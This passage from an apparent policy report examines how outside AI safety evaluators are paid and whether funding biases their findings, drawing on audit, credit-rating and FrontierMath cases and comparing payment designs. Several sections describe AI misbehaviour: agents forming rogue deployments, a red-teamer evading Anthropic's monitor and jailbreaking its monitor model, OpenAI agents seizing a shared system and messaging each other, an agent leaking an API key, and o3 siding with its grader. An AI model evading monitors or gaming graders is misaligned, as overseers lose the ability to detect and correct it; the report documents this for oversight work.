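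The method still requires some trust in Google. According to MINT Lab, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the record of what was running. The model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fit on one chip. A frontier model would need many linked chips, a setup the team has not yet tried. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not whether the model is safe.

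The technical report on the pilot estimates that encryption added under 5% to the computing required, based on measurements by the chip's maker, Nvidia. It identifies the main expense as "the procedural overhead and human coordination required for legal agreements and code review". The 5% figure excludes the work of Google's security, legal and engineering staff, whom OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* thanks for their part in the pilot. It also excludes the development of the software, which OpenMined, a nonprofit, had worked on for nearly a decade with help from more than 400 contributors and support from Coefficient Giving, among others.

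AVERI took no payment for the test. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts API credits from several of them, and credits can't pay a lawyer or an engineer who reviews code. Google employs many of both, while a small evaluator may have to hire them by the hour. If every developer insists on its own agreement, the evaluator may have to pay for that help again each time. Much of this cost should disappear if the parties can reuse the same contract and reviewed code. A donor might therefore widen access more by paying for the contract and code review than by buying computing power.

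### When evaluators make mistakes

Evaluators have had serious failures of their own, and small budgets may not be the cause. For example, Irregular's misconfigured test environment let models reach the public internet. A misconfiguration can result from haste, inexperience or a simple slip, and we can't tell which from the error alone. Much richer organisations have had the same kind of failure.

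OpenAI's record in July is the clearest evidence against explaining the problem by resources alone. Its agents downloaded software through a shared system that did not keep users apart. On 4 July their heavy use caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the flaw that had given agents control of the system, and replaced the system with a fresh copy. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were sending each other messages through the new copy. This happened even though OpenAI had far more money and staff than any outside evaluator and had received a warning only days earlier.

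METR's main security failure had more to do with free resources than with a shortage of them. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personally rented server, outside METR's systems. The Stack's *How a vibe-coded app let hackers use $600k worth of AI tokens* explains that the researcher had used AI to write an app quickly, and a flaw in the app left the server open. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key to METR's account with a model developer, and the agent gave it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR lost no cash because the developer had supplied the credits for free, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes.

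A company that paid for its tokens would probably have noticed the theft when the bill arrived. METR made the same point in The Stack, explaining that its free tokens came with "no natural token spend ceiling". It was also used to heavy traffic and odd error messages, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* and The Stack. The attacker used about $29,000 of credits a day on average, while METR's own people used about $67,000 a day when they investigated OpenAI that summer, so theft on this scale could easily have looked like research.

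METR had published a description of its security only a month before the theft. It required physical or built-in security keys for logging in, limited most services to approved devices and restricted which programs could run on its computers. These rules did little to protect a credential that a researcher had copied to a private server. METR (2026) says it has since clarified its rules on keeping company credentials elsewhere, added spending alerts where it can, and begun to review the security of any app that a researcher makes public. METR could have afforded an alert before the theft, since one costs almost nothing. The reviews take staff time, so a larger security team might have made a difference there.

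The attack in May is better evidence of a need for money. Hackers probed METR's public systems for internal data for some time, and METR learned of the campaign from a tip-off. METR now has people inside two leading AI companies, which makes it a much more attractive target than when it tested models from outside. Each new access agreement gives METR more to protect, so its security costs will rise even if developers provide access and computing for free.

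## Does it matter who pays?

An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason not to upset its client. Suppose a small firm earns $500,000 a year from one developer and hopes to keep that income for four more years. If a harsh report makes the firm ten percentage points more likely to lose the client, the report costs it $200,000 on average, while a milder report costs it nothing unless someone later finds out what the firm left out.

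Money can affect what the public learns even if nobody lies. A developer can keep going back to the evaluators whose reports it liked, which Brundage and colleagues describe as shopping for favourable auditors, and end up with lenient ones even though each may be sincere. The two sides can also agree on a scope that leaves out the awkward question. An evaluator can describe the same result as a failure or as room for improvement. It can also publish nothing, which is the hardest of these to detect because readers don't know that a report is missing.

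Outsiders can rarely tell from public documents whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding about an AI model. The best evidence on how payment affects auditors' reports comes from other fields, where researchers could compare those reports with independent measurements.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to measure its emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. To deter cheating, the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

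Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the work cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

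- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew this could happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

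Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the two groups. In the table, a reading is "just below the limit" if it falls between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
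| Soot and dust readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings that really fell in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors seem to have reported whatever number was least likely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

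Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They filed convenient numbers for paying clients, but reported more pollution, and more accurately, at plants covered by the new rules, which could no longer choose their auditor. So the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of it. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, which gave those plants the most to fear from an accurate report. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because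 a few very dirty plants in the comparison group affect it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

We can't attribute the results to the change in payment alone, because the researchers introduced the parts as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If a central pool paid the fee but plants still picked their auditors, plants could choose lenient ones. With random assignment but no repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its auditor. If the only change were a higher fee, auditors could keep the extra money without doing better work. There is some weaker evidence that the bonus for accuracy had an effect of its own. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time,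 so something else could have caused the jump.

The old system already required certification and rotation and limited each team's workload, but false reports were still common. The cool-off periods and conflict disclosures in OpenAI's embedded pilots are broadly similar rules. They may prevent some abuses, but the developer still chooses the evaluator.

The repeat measurements would be the hardest part of the experiment to copy in AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant. A second team could rerun a fixed set of questions on a model, but couldn't so easily repeat a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The Gujarat regulator also acted on what it learned. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. An accurate report on an AI model won't have the same effect unless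 someone is able and willing to act on it.

### Bond ratings and drug trials

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings. In 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, four years after its rival Moody's did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

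While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase was limited to bonds that put S&P under more pressure, either because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or because its credit was weaker. If S&P had simply become more optimistic about the economy, its ratings would probably have risen more evenly. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies, only one of which was paid by issuers. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

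But a higher rating can also be more accurate. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) argues that a contract with the issuer should help an agency get nonpublic information. He found that after the switch, issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier, relative to investor-paid agencies. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose partly because it had more information.

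Both studies found that ratings rose, but they reached different conclusions about whether the rise was a mistake. Bias would produce the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found. But private information may be most useful for assessing weaker borrowers, which could produce the same pattern without bias.

The part of Bonsall's argument that is useful for AI testing is about information, which a developer can share without paying a fee. METR gets deeper access at Anthropic than most paid evaluators get at any developer.

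Medical researchers have studied the effect of funding for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed this work for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence. Manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were about 27% more likely to report that the product worked than studies with other sponsors, and about 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

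Some of this may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they already expect to work. But a sponsor can also choose to compare its product with a weak treatment, and even a well-run trial will then make the product look better than it is. The equivalent in AI would be a careful test whose scope suits the developer. An evaluator could run that test correctly and still mislead people about how safe the model is.

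### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known dispute about funding in AI testing involves FrontierMath, an Epoch AI benchmark that measures models' mathematical ability rather than their safety. Epoch introduced it in November 2024 with problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

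On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had set a record on the benchmark. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. Before that, nobody had told the public that OpenAI was involved.

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath was much larger than a thank-you suggests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. For that set, OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

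Many contributors didn't know any of this. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or write them up in common online tools. The post's author believed that most contributors expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers fully private, but OpenAI, whose model was about to set the record, already had most of them.

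Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in a reply to the post. He said that Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, and that it hadn't named the lab. He wrote that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal.

He also said that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and what data OpenAI could see. Epoch's official statement says instead that the agreement did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that Epoch needed permission only to reveal publicly that the company was OpenAI. Both accounts could be true if the contract kept the sponsor's name secret but not its existence. Epoch could then have told every contributor the most important fact, that an AI company was the sponsor, from the start.

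Contributors had two worries about OpenAI's access. The first was that OpenAI might train a model on the answers, which would make the model's score meaningless. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had promised not to, but only verbally. When one reader told Epoch to get the promise in writing, a contributor replied that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring either, because nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept it.

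The other worry applies even if OpenAI kept its promise. A company that holds the questions can run the test as often as it likes on experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access. Some readers thought contributors had joined to help warn the world about dangerous progress and had instead helped OpenAI speed it up.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch changed a result. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's reported score of 25% was genuine, but added that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete". The record score available to the public at that point came from a test that OpenAI had paid for and run itself, using questions it owned.

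The episode is only indirect evidence about safety testing, because OpenAI wanted a high score in mathematics, while a developer may prefer a low score on a test of whether its model can help make a weapon. The secrecy is still relevant to safety testing. As the funder, OpenAI decided when the public would learn who had paid, and it allowed disclosure only around the time it had a good result to announce.

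Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now publishes a list of its clients, though it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader who had known Epoch's director for ten years vouched for his good intentions. Another replied that good intentions only affect how long people take to give in to incentives. The Gujarat experiment supports the second reader's view, since the same firms behaved differently as soon as their incentives changed.

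### METR's dependence on access

An evaluator can refuse all payment and still depend on the companies it tests. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside a company could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

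METR took no fee, but it couldn't have written the report without the internal models and private information it got from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That information included, according to METR, reports of incidents in which the companies' agents had misbehaved. One of METR's more reassuring conclusions was that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work. It based this partly on its own experiments and partly on the companies' word that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

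These companies took part voluntarily, and METR plans to repeat the exercise with any that are willing, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk. METR therefore has a reason to keep them willing, much as a paid firm wants to keep its clients. Refusing money also doesn't stop a company from withdrawing if it dislikes a draft. If it could do so without an announcement, readers would see a report on three companies and might never learn that there had been a fourth.

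METR still published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring system. He changed one setting so that the system no longer recognised traffic as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which made it much less likely to check that traffic. Anthropic fixed this within a day. Rein also found that very basic jailbreaks worked on the AI model that did the monitoring, even when he warned it about them. He suspected that the system had another 5 to 20 basic flaws that agents could exploit.

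The report qualified these findings. Rein expected Anthropic to catch a rogue model within days, or at most weeks. When METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the monitoring, the models could barely distinguish the effective ones from the ineffective ones.

The other three companies had no such findings to explain, because only Anthropic had let an outsider attack its systems from the inside. 80,000 Hours points out that this doesn't mean Anthropic was unusually vulnerable. But a company deciding whether to give outsiders access can see that the most open of the four got the most bad publicity. Evaluators know this too and may hold back to avoid scaring companies off, whether or not a company pays them.

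### The case for paid evaluators

Defenders of paid evaluation can say that without it there would often be less testing. Epoch approached several other potential funders for FrontierMath before it turned to OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. One reader of the LessWrong post estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Without OpenAI, Epoch might have built a smaller benchmark or none at all. A fee can also cover specialist staff whom donors won't pay for, and a developer's payments can grow with the amount of work it wants done.

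METR and the government institutes get access without charging developers, which weakens the argument that evaluators must charge to get it. But METR needs donors to do this, and a new evaluator without donors may have to choose between charging developers and closing down.

Defenders also point to reputation. If people catch an evaluator going easy on a client, its next favourable report is worth little, even to the client. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. News of such leniency should therefore spread quickly.

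Whether reputation helps depends on who is buying. In Gujarat it made matters worse, because plants were the customers and a reputation for leniency brought in work. An AI developer may also want a lenient evaluator, but it needs regulators, customers and journalists to believe the result, so it gains little by hiring one with no credibility. This should protect against obvious leniency, but it does much less to prevent a narrow scope or mild wording, which readers are unlikely to notice.

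The FrontierMath dispute is a fair test of this argument. Once people learned about the contract, several said they would trust Epoch less, and Epoch soon announced new disclosure rules. But this happened only after OpenAI had let Epoch reveal the funding, and a conflict of interest can't hurt anyone's reputation until people know about it.

Paid evaluators do sometimes publish results that their clients won't like, as Epoch did in April 2025. It tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath and reported a score of about 10%, far below the 25% OpenAI had announced in December. TechCrunch reported innocent explanations for the gap. The released model was not the version OpenAI had tested, and Epoch had used an updated set of problems. An evaluator that wanted to please its client could have used those differences as an excuse not to publish.

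That example concerns mathematics. The closest one in safety testing comes from Apollo Research, which generally charges for its work. Apollo found that o3 sided with the grader more often later in training, at least in one scenario, which doesn't reflect well on OpenAI's training methods. But there is no public record of whether OpenAI paid for that research, so it may not be a case of a paid evaluator criticising its client.

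Examples like these show that payment doesn't always keep evaluators silent. We can't use them to estimate how often it does, because nobody can cite a finding that an evaluator withheld.

### Measuring the effect in AI

To learn how often payment changes the findings, researchers would have to compare evaluators that developers pay with those they don't. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identifies who pays for the evaluations that developers cite, but funding data alone can't show whether paid evaluators reach milder conclusions. Brundage and colleagues base their argument on incentives and the record of other industries.

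Following the bond studies, researchers could compare what paid and unpaid evaluators reported about the same models. But the evaluators have usually tested for different things. For example, METR might report how long a task GPT-5.5 can complete, while Apollo reports whether it deceives people, and those results can't show which evaluator was more lenient. Researchers would also need to know who was paid, which is often confidential under the evaluators' contracts.

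Another obstacle is the small number of outside evaluations. If unpaid evaluators reported a serious problem in 40% of their tests and paid ones in 30%, a study would need about 700 tests, half from each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The funding map found only about 166 outside evaluations. A study in which paid and unpaid evaluators ran the same test on the same models could use fewer tests, but a developer would have to give both groups access.

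## How could evaluators be paid without depending on the company they test?

A developer has leverage over an evaluator if it pays the evaluator, chooses it or can replace it next year. Removing only one of these sources of leverage may not help much, which is why the Gujarat researchers stopped the plants from choosing or paying their own auditors.

CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying the Accenture staff who will test its models, but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. That leaves open who would choose the evaluators.

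The table compares five designs. In the last one, a government licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI companies against set safety criteria.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can dismiss it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment with independence rules | The developer | The developer | The developer, by not renewing the contract | Evaluators soften reports to win more work |
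| Pooled industry fund | Several developers, voluntarily, perhaps with donors | The fund | The fund | Developers threaten to stop contributing |
| Compulsory levy | All large developers, by law | An independent body, if the law says so | The same body | Developers keep the choice, or industry gains control of the body |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | The government | Ministers or senior officials | Political pressure, budget cuts or no power to demand access |
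| Licensed IVOs paid by developers | The developer | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The developer; the government can also withdraw the licence | Developers choose the most lenient licence holder |

### Direct payment with independence rules

This design would change the least, because developers already pay some evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary minimum standard, AEF-1, bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

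SecureBio, which helped write the AEF-1 standard, asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests and accepts no money from others. In each public report, it discloses whether it received funding and whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. But AEF-1 was written partly by the evaluators it applies to, and because it is voluntary, an evaluator that broke its rules would mainly risk embarrassment.

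Brundage and colleagues recommend stricter rules:

- **Revenue share:** An audit firm shouldn't depend on any single client for a material part of its revenue. Other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.
- **Shareholdings:** The lead auditor shouldn't directly own shares in the company and should disclose indirect conflicts, such as shares held through a fund. Others on the team should disclose any shares they own.
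- **Cool-off periods:** These should apply to moves in both directions between developers and their auditors.
- **Other business:** Firms should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and similar work.
- **Disclosure:** Public registers should list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

A specialist evaluator would find the revenue limit hard to meet. If its income came equally from five developers, each would account for 20%, twice the stricter limit. To get each share down to 10%, the evaluator would have to earn half its income elsewhere, for example by testing AI products for banks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say the limit may need to be higher for frontier AI.

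A large consulting firm could easily meet the revenue limit, but one like Accenture might still have a conflict under the rule on other business. A regulator would need both rules, and perhaps few organisations with the right expertise would satisfy both.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting people who have recently left a developer work on an audit as subcontractors with narrow technical tasks, but not lead it, so that cool-off periods don't shut out too many experts. They recognise that the lead auditor could then be in charge in name only, while a subcontractor does the real work. One remedy they mention is to make lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

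Even with these rules, the developer can hire a different evaluator next time. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted the field to make progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. They also wanted standard contract terms, to make it harder for developers to shop for favourable auditors. The embedded pilots that autumn still had different terms for each evaluator.

### A pooled industry fund

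In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Their model comes from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the inspection bodies known as TÜV, which now also inspect cars and medical devices.

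Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending covers lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The top companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie say this is in the same range as the average financial audit fee for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

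Under this formula, contributions would rise automatically as companies build more. But a developer that rents computing power from a cloud company may have much less capital spending than one that owns its data centres, even if their models are equally dangerous. The formula would need to count rented computing too.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie expect this to help with antitrust concerns, which can arise when competitors pool their money. The fund would set minimum standards for evaluators, such as a record of red-teaming and good security. Evaluators would also get a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

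The fund would move evaluators to a different company after a set period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also supports rotation, because an evaluator who works with the same developer for years may become too comfortable there. But an evaluator who has spent a year learning one company's systems would have to start again at another. Rotation would also send people who know one company's secrets to work at a competitor.

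#### The AI Safety Fund

Some of the largest developers already have a common fund, though it serves a different purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes a pool of more than $10 million, established in October 2023. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund has made two rounds of grants.

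The second round gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, an average of at least $450,000 each. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund chose them from over 100 proposals. SecureBio received money to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Faculty received money for automated red-teaming in biology. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

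These grants pay for research and new tests, which evaluators can use on many models. They don't pay anyone to check a particular company's next release, which Koivula and Tlaie's fund would do. The existing fund had also announced only $10 million for its whole lifetime, a fifth of the roughly $50 million that one company would pay at the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range.

The AI Safety Fund also shows that a pooled fund can lose its independent manager. A nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, and Koivula and Tlaie cite this arrangement as a precedent for their own fund. But Meridian announced in June 2025, a month before their article came out, that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum now manages the money, so an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic decides on grants to organisations that test those companies' models. There is no evidence that this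 has influenced a grant, and the Forum describes the selection as rigorous. Still, a new fund would need a plan for replacing its manager without handing the job to the companies.

Pooling can also make an evaluator's own funding rules harder to apply. Apollo Research won't accept a separate grant from an organisation it evaluates. It received one of the 11 grants, to build monitors for deceptive AI agents, from a pool that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had helped fund. Apollo could reasonably say that no single developer chose to give it the money, and that this is the point of a pool. But someone looking only for direct gifts from developers would miss this funding.

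#### What happens when a company leaves

Even a well-managed voluntary pool is vulnerable to pressure from its contributors, because they can leave. Suppose four companies each contribute $25 million a year, and one threatens to leave after a harsh report. Its departure would cut the fund's income by a quarter, and several evaluators might lose their contracts. The fund's managers would therefore have a reason to send that company a more agreeable evaluator next time, even if they never discussed it with the company.

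Contributors to a pooled fund may also share interests. An evaluator paid from the pool doesn't have to please any one developer, but all the developers benefit if the public thinks frontier AI is safe. They might also agree about how much testing is enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes practices for outside assessments "where appropriate". If the fund let companies decide when an assessment was appropriate, it could choose evaluators independently and still never be asked to have the riskiest models checked.

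### A compulsory levy

A government could stop developers from leaving the pool by requiring them to pay. If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% of their revenue would raise $100 million annually. That is about ten times the announced size of the AI Safety Fund and enough to pay for 52 trials like Active Site's laboratory study.

The amount is a poor guide to how independent the testing would be. Three developers with annual revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion would pay $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. If the law let each company spend its contribution on an evaluator of its choice, the largest would have $60 million a year to hand out. As with direct payment, evaluators would compete for the money and the company could give it to the one with the gentlest reports, but more money would be at stake.

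If an independent body collected the levy and assigned the evaluators, the largest company would pay $60 million regardless of who tested its models or what they found. The small firm in the earlier example stood to lose $200,000 on average by publishing a harsh report. Here it would lose nothing, provided that the body didn't ask the developer whether to use the firm again. Even a routine survey of developers' satisfaction with their evaluators could restore the incentive to soften reports.

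The body could assign evaluators at random only when several of them can do the same job. Many engineers can measure smoke from a chimney, but few people can judge whether a model would help someone modify a virus. If only two organisations were qualified, a developer could try to win favour with both, perhaps by offering jobs to their staff. The levy would therefore still need cooling-off periods and rules on shareholdings.

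The evaluator would also need a legal right to see the model and the company's records. Without one, a developer could answer a friendly evaluator's questions in an hour and a strict evaluator's in a week. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Companies would then have less reason to withhold evidence, but someone would have to settle disputes about which refusals were justified.

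Revenue is an imperfect basis for the levy. Companies already calculate it for their accounts, but it may have little to do with how dangerous their models are. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a frontier model and owe nothing because it had no sales. A levy on capital spending or computing power would apply to that company earlier, though it would be harder to calculate. The law could also set a minimum payment for anyone who trains a model above a certain size.

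Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could greatly expand the auditing field. They don't recommend a levy or any other payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives to direct payment work.

### Government testing

Governments can fund testing on a large scale with public money. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year. The government hires the testers and decides what they investigate, so a developer can't replace them with a more lenient team.

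Public money doesn't necessarily give testers any power over the developer, and it didn't with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the British institute needed six hours of expert red-teaming to find a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. But the institute couldn't properly test that version, and OpenAI was free to release the model anyway.

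A testing institute can also come under political pressure. The same newsletter relays a report that the US Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but changed its mind while he was starting the job. The report shows how quickly a government can change who leads its testing, though it doesn't show that anyone wanted softer tests.

Governments may also want AI companies to succeed. Some buy the companies' products or hope for the jobs and tax revenue they bring. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, from June 2026, cites reports that senior officials in the Trump administration had discussed taking shares in major AI companies. If the government did that, CAISI would be testing companies whose share price the government wanted to rise. Under the rule Brundage and colleagues propose, a person with such shares couldn't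 lead an audit.

Not all companies oppose government tests. In a policy proposal published that month, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models, but said CAISI shouldn't be able to approve or block a release. Under that plan, the government could discover a serious danger and tell the public, but the developer would still decide what to do about it.

### Licensed verification organisations

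The policy nonprofit Fathom put forward its plan for IVOs in June 2025. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence gives evaluators a reason to resist that pressure, because the government can revoke it if they approve a dangerous model to please a client, and they would then lose all their other clients too.

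The threat of losing a license only deters false reports if the government finds out about them. In Gujarat, the threat of losing certification didn't stop auditors from filing false reports. A licensing body for AI would have to check some of the IVOs' work, and it would need its own skilled staff to do that.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would write standards, certify auditors, examine the quality of their audits and withdraw credentials where necessary. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Koivula and Tlaie write that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions from consulting for the company and ignored signs of fraud. American companies still pay their own auditors, so the board can police this conflict of interest but hasn't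 removed it.

The cost of a review depends partly on what the IVO examines. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only to a specific version of a system and specific uses. If the developer updates the model, the IVO should review it again. A company that released a new version every two months would therefore need six reviews a year, though some could be short.

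Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to examine how employers, hospitals and other organisations use AI, instead of concentrating on catastrophic risks from frontier models. A model might need an independent check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's authors, runs an evaluation company that could gain from this broad mandate. The group's argument that harm depends on how people use a model is still sound, but a broad mandate would require many more evaluators.

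The more power an IVO has over a developer, the more it matters who chooses the IVO. In June 2026, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require frontier developers to retain an IVO for regular audits. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate and what the company should do differently. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would force companies to do whatever the IVO considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

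Suppose a strict IVO would delay a release by three months and a lenient one wouldn't. A developer that earned $1 billion a month from its newest model could lose up to $3 billion by choosing the strict one. Giving IVOs the power to delay releases would make their findings matter, but it would also give developers a much stronger reason to hire the lenient one. A bill that gives IVOs this power should therefore let someone other than the developer choose the IVO.

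### What current rules require

Only some of the rules on outside testing are legally binding. Most of the table's details about American laws come from Kalkar and colleagues.

| Rule | Status | What it requires or promises | Who approves or chooses evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary to sign | Independent outside evaluations, with exceptions | The developer finds a qualified evaluator |
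| California SB 813 | Enacted, September 2026 | A state designation for IVOs; no duty on developers to use one | A state agency approves IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, September 2026 | AI auditors must register by 2029 | The state keeps the register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, July 2026 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Auditors must be qualified professionals |
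| Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed, July 2026 | Assessments of large frontier developers every six months | The Department of Commerce licenses IVOs |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Companies work with an outside auditor or evaluator | The company |

Developers that sign the EU code are legally presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, but Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. The code's exemption for developers that can't find an evaluator is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer might also fail to find one because it offered poor terms.

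In the summer of 2026, European officials were still working out what should count as an independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively set for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications that outside organisations should have.

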